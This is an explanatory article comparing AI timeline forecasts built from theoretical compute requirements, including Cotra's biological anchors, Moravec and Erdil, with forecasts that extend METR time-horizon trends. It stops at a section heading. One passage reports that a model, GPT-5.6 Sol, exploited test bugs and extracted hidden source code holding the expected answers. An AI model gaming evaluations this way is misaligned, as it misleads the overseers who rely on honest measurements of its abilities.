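# Why forecasts based on recent AI progress give earlier dates than forecasts based on theoretical requirements

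## Two ways to forecast when advanced AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. It is usually a probability distribution over years, but most readers see only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters define AGI differently and some have replaced the term with narrower milestones. Medians published in 2026 for various milestones ranged from 2027 to 2050.

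Requirements-based forecasts estimate what an advanced AI system should need, mostly in computation, and when that much will be available. Trend-based forecasts extend a measured trend in the performance, usefulness or revenue of AI to a chosen threshold. They have usually given earlier dates than requirements-based forecasts, sometimes by decades.

### A short example of each

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known requirements-based forecast. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) used the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. This computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. A 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio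 Anchors?*, puts the gap between GPT-3 and a transformative system at about twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. It reports that Cotra expected the available computation, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that pace, closing the gap would take a little under 22 years, until about 2042. Cotra's full calculation weighed many possible requirements instead of one and gave a later median, about 2050.

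The trend-based example uses time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculates that if the horizon doubles every 170 days, a model will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. That is between eight and nine doublings, which multiply the horizon almost 400 times, so the calculation starts from tasks of a little under half an hour. It doesn't use any estimate of how much computation a mind requires.

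### Distance over speed

Both examples do the same sum:

years to arrival = distance to the threshold / speed of approach

Because the quantities grow by multiplication, distance and speed are logarithms. If something stands at X today, must reach Y, and grows by a factor g each year, then

years to arrival = log(Y / X) / log(g)

Base-ten logarithms give the distance in orders of magnitude, and base-two logarithms give it in doublings. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings. A forecaster can multiply the number of doublings by the doubling time, which is how long the growing quantity takes to double.

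The time needed to reach a threshold depends on the threshold's logarithm, so when the trend is fast, even a much higher threshold delays the forecast date only a little. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wondered whether the milestone he was dating would require a time horizon of one month or one hundred years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, or about ten doublings. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives his estimate of the doubling time as four months. At that pace, AI would reach the longer horizon less than three and a half years after the shorter one.

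Cotra's uncertainty about the threshold was much larger. In a 2023 literature review, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the range of her requirements as 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP. At 3.6-fold growth a year, crossing those 28 orders of magnitude takes fifty years. The assumed growth rate matters just as much. Astral Codex Ten reports actual growth of 10.7-fold a year, which cuts the 22 years in the example to under twelve.

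Assuming a constant speed is a simplification. The AI Futures Project points out that limits on chips, investment and energy could slow progress, while AI that takes over part of AI research could speed it up. To allow for such changes, a forecaster has to add up each year's progress until the total reaches the threshold.

### What each method measures and what it assumes

A requirements-based forecaster measures inputs: how much companies spend on computation, how fast its price falls, and how much efficiency researchers gain from better algorithms. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. These figures don't measure what an AI system can do, so the forecaster also assumes a training requirement, which is the effective compute needed to train the kind of system being forecast. Nobody has trained such a system, so the requirement has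 to be estimated from other evidence. Cotra, for example, uses evidence from biology.

The method also assumes that people will know how to build the system once they have enough computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, criticized both assumptions. He distrusted the biological comparisons and expected some new paradigm to make the whole calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, which recounts the objection, no such shift had occurred as of 2026.

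Trend-based forecasters measure outputs, so they can observe both the current position and the recent speed, but they still have to choose the threshold. The AI Futures Project has mostly forecast when the automated coder will arrive, meaning AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. If none does, the distance in the formula is undefined. Partly for this reason, in August 2026 they began to extend a second trend, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers.

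Revenue can also be extrapolated. The AI Futures Project started with yearly revenue of about $20 billion for the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold a year, and extended the trend to $100 trillion, which is on the scale of the world economy. The trend reaches that level around the end of 2031. Here too, the group admits that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

Trend-based forecasters also assume that the test tasks represent real work. The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he argues that real research tasks are messier than test tasks, and that the ones AI can complete are much shorter than the extrapolations imply. He reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October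 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, a trend line that fits the test results perfectly can still give a date that is too early.

The AI Futures Project's model has features of both methods. Like Cotra's, it uses effective compute and has a training requirement. But it sets that requirement by extrapolating METR's test results, whereas Cotra based hers on the brain, so the model counts here as trend-based.

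### The headline dates

The table compares Cotra's forecast and two from the AI Futures Project with two others. Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model uses Cotra's method for setting the requirement and adds the speed-up from AI that automates AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panellists gave their own judgement and could use either method or neither.

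| Forecast | Published | Method | What it dates | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | September 2020 | Requirements-based | Transformative AI, with an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's | About 2050 |
| Davidson | 2023 | Requirements-based | AGI | 2040 or 2043, in different accounts |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Trend-based | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo); mid-2032 (Lifland) |
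| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Trend-based | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | Expert judgement | AGI on a demanding definition, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Secondary accounts of the older forecasts disagree by a few years. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the 2020 report's median as about 2050, while Epoch AI gives 2052 and Astral Codex Ten gives 2053. For Davidson's model, the AI Futures Project gives 2040 as the result with the settings he chose, and Astral Codex Ten gives a median of 2043.

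The trend-based forecasts in the table do give the earlier dates. This doesn't prove that the method is the reason, because the forecasts also concern different events and were made at different times. An automated coder writes software, which is a much smaller development than an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The superhuman AI researcher forecast for November 2026 is a different milestone again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update gives a probability of 35% to 65% before 2028 for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, which is closer to what Cotra and Davidson were forecasting.

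Changing only the wording of a question can move the median forecast by more than any gap in the table. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for full automation of all human occupations.

The date of writing matters because forecasters change their estimates as they learn. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040, according to Epoch AI. She now works at METR, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence, read naively, points to extreme superintelligence within a year. But a recent forecast isn't necessarily an early one, as the expert panel's 2050 shows.

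Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single influence on their 2027 median was a METR report of 5 November 2026. METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was running about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Lifland as saying that his median for the superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030. Thezvi, who had the same evidence, puts the chance of arrival in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones.

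Forecast dates also vary widely within each method. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later, and it attributes the change more to fixes in its model than to new evidence. Among requirements-based forecasts, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists a conservative median of 2090 from Cotra's report, forty years after her best guess. The AI Futures Project also says that updating Davidson's model with newer data on computation and algorithms gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, the same range as many trend-based forecasts.

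Requirements-based forecasts have not always looked late. Cotra's had the earliest median of the five models in Epoch AI's 2023 review of the field. The review separated explicit models from forecasts by judgement, rather than requirements from trends. It divided the models into "inside-view" ones, such as Cotra's, which use detailed data on factors like computation and algorithms, and "outside-view" ones, which rely on broad historical base rates. The best-rated outside-view model, another of Davidson's, estimated how likely success is after decades of unsuccessful attempts, and had a median beyond 2100.

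The judgement-based forecasts in that review were mostly earlier still. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong track record, had a median of 2043, and the forecasting site Metaculus had 2039. Epoch AI suspected that most of these forecasters were looking at recent progress in machine learning and at trends in the inputs to research. Forecasts based on computation were therefore earlier than forecasts based on base rates, and became late by comparison only once forecasters had performance trends to extend.

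Two explanations of the present gap concern how forecasters handle evidence. The first is that trend-based forecasters have a recency bias, giving the latest observations more weight than they deserve, which would make their dates too early. The second is that requirements-based forecasters started from a mis-specified prior, a probability distribution whose centre, width or built-in growth rates were wrong. Their dates would then be wrong even if the rest of their reasoning were sound, and the alleged error would make them too late. Both explanations can be true, in which case the best estimate lies somewhere between the early and late dates.

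## How forecasts from theoretical requirements are calculated

### Brain-based forecasts before 2020

Hans Moravec, later a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making requirements-based forecasts in the early 1970s. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, believed that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and concluded that a machine would need about a trillion (10¹²) operations a second. The computers available to AI researchers could do a million. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that people at the time thought his estimate far too pessimistic.

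*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates how many operations a second the brain performs, plots how fast the price of computing is falling, and finds the year in which a machine of a chosen price will match the brain. Moravec started with the retina because he could compare its job directly with that of a robot vision program. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

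Forecasters then calculate the date from the trend in the price of computing. In Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, a new Apple laptop costs $1,600 and runs at a little over 500 million instructions a second, or roughly 300 million per $1,000. Reaching 10¹⁴ instructions a second per $1,000 takes just over 18 doublings. At the 18-month doubling time Moravec reported for the 1980s, that takes about 27 years, which gives a date in the mid-2020s. He expected $1,000 machines with the power of a brain in the 2020s, but robots that could rival human intelligence in 2050.

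The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 2001. His figures, as given in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), appear below beside Moravec's successive estimates.

| Forecast | Operations a second | Machine | Expected date of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer | About 2000 |
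| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | 2023 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold in 25 years, which delays his forecast by only about ten years at 18 months per doubling. His choice of machine matters more. In 1998 the biggest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of a hundred of his target. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when human labor is so cheap, and that AI would have to wait for a $1,000 version. At the same doubling rate, that 20,000-fold difference in price adds about 21 years. The choice of machine also explains why Yudkowsky can attribute to Moravec's 1988 book a forecast of strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach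 10¹³ operations a second, while Moravec remembers predicting 2020 or 2030 for a $10,000 computer.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, expected computers running at 10¹⁸ FLOP a second to be commonplace by 2020 and human-level AI to arrive around 2025 to 2028, according to the blogger Al Fin (2009) in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He kept the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011 and has changed it little since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives a 50% chance of an agent by 2028 that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, with full AGI three to six years later.

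Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. But a computer that fast can't do anything until somebody programs or trains it, and by 2020 AI companies were using far more computation to train a model than to run one copy of it.

### Cotra's anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) built her training requirement from six hypotheses, or "anchors". Each compares training a transformative AI (TAI) model, using 2020 methods, with something in biology.

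The lifetime anchor assumes that training a model takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, and Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so the raw total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Her median for this anchor is 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times higher. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), she raised the estimate because human engineers seldom match nature's efficiency and because AI companies had already trained models with computation near the low end of the range without transformative effects.

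The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, with the brainpower of a nematode worm on average. If a nematode performs about 10⁴ FLOP a second, the total over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

For the other four anchors, Cotra used a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

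F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. K and α describe how the number of data points needed for training, K × P^α, grows with the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point.

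Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she thought the architectures of 2020 were somewhat less sophisticated than biology. Existing networks performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran, and she thought a model working at human speed would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, judging by how fast people talk, type and react. Dividing F by both figures gives a range for P of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

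Cotra was least sure about H. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse, so it is different from METR's time horizon. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback after every word. Cotra thought models trained on short horizons could do work such as customer service, booking appointments and routine coding, and could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years, in which case a single data point could be years long.

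She therefore split the neural network hypothesis into three anchors. Short horizons run from one subjective second to about 17 minutes, medium ones to about 12 days, and long ones to about 32 years. If a short-horizon model has an H of 30 seconds and needs 3 × 10¹³ data points, a figure that fits her results, training it takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹³, or about 10³¹ FLOP. A horizon a million times longer raises this to about 10³⁷ FLOP.

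The genome anchor keeps the brain-like value of F but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, which is under a billion. A model with so few parameters needs far less data, so its compute requirement is lower than that of a medium-horizon neural network, even with a long horizon.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
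| Lifetime | Takes as much computation as a brain growing up, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per data point | 10³¹ |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, years per data point | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, minutes to days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, weeks to years per data point | 10³⁸ |
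| Evolution | Takes as much computation as all nervous systems in history | 10⁴¹ |

Epoch AI gives slightly different medians for three of these: 10³² for the short horizon, 10³³ for the genome and 10³⁷ for the long horizon.

Cotra then weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. She gave 30% to the medium horizon, 35% to the short and long horizons combined, 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors, and 5% to the lifetime anchor. (Epoch AI divides the 35% into 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, though its figures don't always match the report's.) The last 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

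The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have about 30% of the weight, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total above half. The overall median therefore falls within the medium-horizon anchor, near 10³⁵ FLOP. The gap of twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and a transformative model comes from this median.

### From a requirement to a probability for each year

Cotra needed three more forecasts to turn FLOP into dates. She assumed that:

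- better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor;
- the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold;
- spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

Ajeya Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was deliberately cautious. According to Epoch AI, the study she relied on had found a 44-fold gain in efficiency for image recognition between 2012 and 2018, a doubling time of a little over a year. She doubted that researchers would make gains as fast for a transformative model, because nobody could yet train one and improve it by trial and error.

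Multiplied together, the three trends give growth in effective compute of about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. At that rate, effective compute takes about two and a half years to grow tenfold. Astral Codex Ten's figure of 3.6-fold a year is higher, probably because it includes the fast rise in spending before 2025. Actual growth turned out to be faster than both figures.

Suppose the largest project in 2025 could afford 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, a round number for illustration. The medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ is about seven and a half orders of magnitude higher. Dividing that gap by growth of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year gives 19 years, so the project could afford to train the model in 2044.

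On the same assumptions, the other anchors give very different dates. The lifetime requirement is affordable by 2028, the short horizon by about 2035, the long horizon by 2053 and the evolution anchor by 2061. Uncertainty about biology that spans thirteen orders of magnitude therefore leads to a 33-year range of dates. Each anchor is also a distribution. The medium horizon, for example, covers a thousandfold range of H, which changes the date by almost eight years.

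Cotra's ceilings push the later dates in the range back further. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending doubled every two years, spending would reach 1% of the 2020 US economy, a little over $200 billion, around 2040. After that, effective compute would grow only through cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and each order of magnitude would take about four years. This would delay the medium-horizon date by two years, to 2046, and the long-horizon date from 2053 to about 2061.

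To get a probability for a given year, Cotra estimated how much computation a project could afford by then, found the share of each anchor's distribution below that amount after adjusting for algorithmic progress, and added up the weighted shares. A crude version uses only each anchor's median. By 2050 the project in the example can afford the median lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon requirements, so the probability is roughly 60%. Cotra's full calculation gives about 47%, because part of every distribution lies above its median.

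Her estimated probabilities were about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The probability is well short of 100% in 2100 because she had set aside 10% and because the ceilings put some of the highest requirements out of reach. She thought the early probabilities were too high, because a project with enough computation in the next few years might still lack data or run into regulation, and the later ones too low, because researchers would probably have found some quite different route by late in the century.

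Cotra's 2022 update brought her median forward to 2040. She lowered the requirement by setting a lower bar for transformative AI, which she now pictured as AI that can automate AI research, and by treating it as more likely that short-horizon training would be enough. She also gave more weight to the chance that AI would speed up its own development, which her original calculation had mostly left out.

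### What Davidson's model and GATE add

In Cotra's 2020 forecast, AI becomes transformative at a single threshold, and progress toward it doesn't depend on how good AI already is. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) drops both simplifications. Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, would need about 10,000 times less, or 10³² FLOP. Between those points, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute.

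AI then takes over some of the work of designing chips and improving algorithms. How much this helps depends on the tasks that still need people. Suppose research consists of ten equally demanding tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do eight of them with almost no human work. Researchers can then concentrate on the other two and finish up to five times as much research, a limit that holds until AI learns another task. The bottleneck is milder in Davidson's model, where researchers can partly make up for a scarce task by doing more of an abundant one. Investors in the model also spend more once they see how useful AI has become.

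The four orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100% would take about ten years at Cotra's steady growth of 2.5-fold a year. Davidson's median was about three years. The feedback in Davidson's model helps explain why it reaches AGI in the early 2040s, before Cotra's median, even though his requirement is ten times higher than hers.

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, also models AI as automating a growing share of tasks as effective compute increases, but it focuses mainly on the economy. Davidson chose rules for how fast investment would rise, whereas GATE calculates the split between consumption today and investment in chips and research that makes people best off over time. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computation, which automates more tasks. If investors can foresee the gains, they have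 reason to spend heavily long before AI can do most jobs.

Both models still require as an input an estimate of the effective compute at which AI can do everything, and the evidence for that number is no better than it was in 2020. They also require an estimate of how the share of work that is automated rises as effective compute approaches that level. The second is easier to check because economists can compare it with the work AI is doing now.

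### Erdil's estimate of the computation needed to run AI workers

Moravec asked how much computation it takes to run a mind, and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, asked the same about the whole workforce. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that AI won't automate all remote work until the world has enough computation to run the AI systems that would do it. A company has to pay for computation every time a model does a job, in addition to paying once to train it.

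Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the same as Cotra's central estimate, so eight billion brains perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's datacentre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, less than a two-thousandth of that. If computation keeps getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years. Erdil assumes a generous $10 trillion a year of spending on datacentres, about a hundred times what companies spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024. That would buy 10²⁶ FLOP a second throughout the year, ten times the total for human brains. This calculation is one of his reasons for a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work.

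One objection is that computers usually do a task far more cheaply than people as soon as they can do it at all. Erdil replies that this advantage has been shrinking as AI takes on harder tasks. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the research reports that OpenAI's Deep Research produces. He expects the advantage to be smallest on the last tasks to be automated, which are the ones evolution has best equipped people to do. In early 2025, AI companies were earning only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip's worth of computation, which is close to the world's yearly output per person, and the figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out.

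Erdil admits that his threshold is only a rough guide. It counts everyone's brain, including those of children and manual workers, which seems high for a forecast about remote work. Lowering it by a factor of ten, to parity with human brains, would bring the date forward by four or five years at the pace his figures imply. Erdil also extrapolated Nvidia's revenue to $20 trillion a year, his estimate of worldwide wages for work that can be done remotely. Revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if growth didn't slow, but he expected it to slow, and gave full automation within ten years a probability of about 30%. His 20-year estimate therefore depends on his judgement about trends as well as on the comparison with the brain.

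### The case for the method, and Yudkowsky's objection

Erdil says that trend-based forecasters have no benchmark that measures whether AI can do all remote work. Requirements-based forecasters can start from the human brain, which has general intelligence and whose size and speed are roughly known. Epoch AI adds that computation is easy to measure, and that several machine learning ideas worked well only decades after their invention, once researchers had enough computation to use them.

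In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky called Cotra's method the best available way to get a best guess. He considered it less trustworthy than a model of how COVID-19 spreads, because Cotra's method is more complicated and has little track record.

Yudkowsky thinks forecasters should not start from the brain. In his account, the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. They can learn from biology how much computation evolution used, but evolution's methods were quite unlike an engineer's, and he sees no reason why engineers should need a similar amount. He points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast that AGI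 will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People see at once that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky says they use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts of computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either one turns computation into thought.

Yudkowsky also thinks that estimates assuming today's methods will usually be too high, because as knowledge accumulates, people find ways to build a mind with less computation. In 2006, someone might have proposed re-running evolution, which would take 10⁴³ operations. By 2020, gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections, had made that figure look far too high. Yudkowsky expected some later advance to make Cotra's figures look far too high as well. He wouldn't commit to a date, but Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions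 a not entirely serious bet in which he took even odds on 2030.

Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computation needed halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that this rate gives absurd results when applied to the past, because it implies that someone with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times as much computation could have matched any deep-learning result of 2021. He finds this very hard to believe, since researchers in 2006 could barely train a network more than a few layers deep. This is a serious problem for the calculation, because a halving time describes how quickly the computation needed for a task falls once people can do it, and reflects little of the effect of inventions that make new tasks possible.

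In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published a month before Yudkowsky's essay, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard and defended the method as a way of setting limits. He argued that by the time someone can afford to train a transformative model by brute force, somebody will either do so or have already found a cheaper way. Cotra's report contains the same argument, and Karnofsky repeated it in his later reply to Yudkowsky. If the argument is right, Yudkowsky's point about cheaper methods is compatible with the estimate and means only that AI will probably arrive before the estimated date.

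This works only if brute force can produce the system at all, which Yudkowsky also doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Later models from the same family went much further, which is evidence against his view, although companies have changed how they train the models as well as making them larger.

Cotra treated 2050 as a central estimate because she thought the delays her model ignored might roughly cancel out the cheaper routes it ignored. Her forecast therefore conflicts with a trend-based forecast of 2030, whereas an upper limit of 2050 would be compatible with it. Karnofsky's own median at the time was about 2060, later than the date he was defending as an upper limit, because he thought claims of such an enormous change should carry a burden of proof.

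## How forecasts from recent progress are calculated

### How METR measures a time horizon

Trend-based forecasters need a measure of AI ability, rather than a figure for the brain, and it must have risen steadily for years and still have room to rise. Most AI tests can measure little further progress once models approach full marks. Time horizons have no top score, because someone can always write a longer task. The AI Futures Project considered METR's time-horizon benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

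METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper's tasks come from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, plus 66 new, shorter tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. (For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and relies on estimates.) It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

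P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. In 2025 it was typically about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to b = 1. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would then have an 80% horizon of one hour and a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short.

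A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The AI has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on each one varies. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the problem. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

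METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Two models are enough for a rough estimate. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months. The result depends on which years are included. METR (2026) gets a doubling time of about seven months from all models since 2019, while *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that result, gets about three and a half months from the recent ones.

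A straight line on this chart means exponential growth. In its original data, which ran to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR didn't fit a curve that levels off, because it had seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

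### The latest values, and where the tasks run out

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reads the first four values below from METR's chart. The other two come from later reports of METR's results.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
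| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About one working week |

The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is a thirteenfold range, or 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the final date in a forecast based on this model alone could vary by 15 months, depending on where in the interval the forecast starts.

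The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that the model failed, and it needs such tasks to estimate a horizon precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member counts 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

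Cheating by models also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how the cheating attempts are treated, and that METR considers none of these values reliable.

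*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work on which models do worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. So the trend had continued beyond the range that the old tasks could measure.

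### Choosing a target

The target horizon is a requirement in the same sense as Cotra's FLOP figures, and forecasters have little more evidence for it.

In 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Nikola Jurkovic together forecast when AI could replace a leading company's programmers, but they disagreed about the 80% horizon it would need. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Lifland chose ten years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real programming and its human testers don't know the code in advance.

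At about 167 working hours a month, Jurkovic's target is 250 hours and Lifland's is 20,000. The best 80% horizon at the time was 15 minutes, so Jurkovic's target was ten doublings away and Lifland's a little over sixteen. The extra doublings, a little over six, take 3.7 years at METR's original pace of one every seven months, and about two years at one every four months. Both figures assume a steady pace, and many forecasters expect the pace to change.

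### The AI 2027 timelines model

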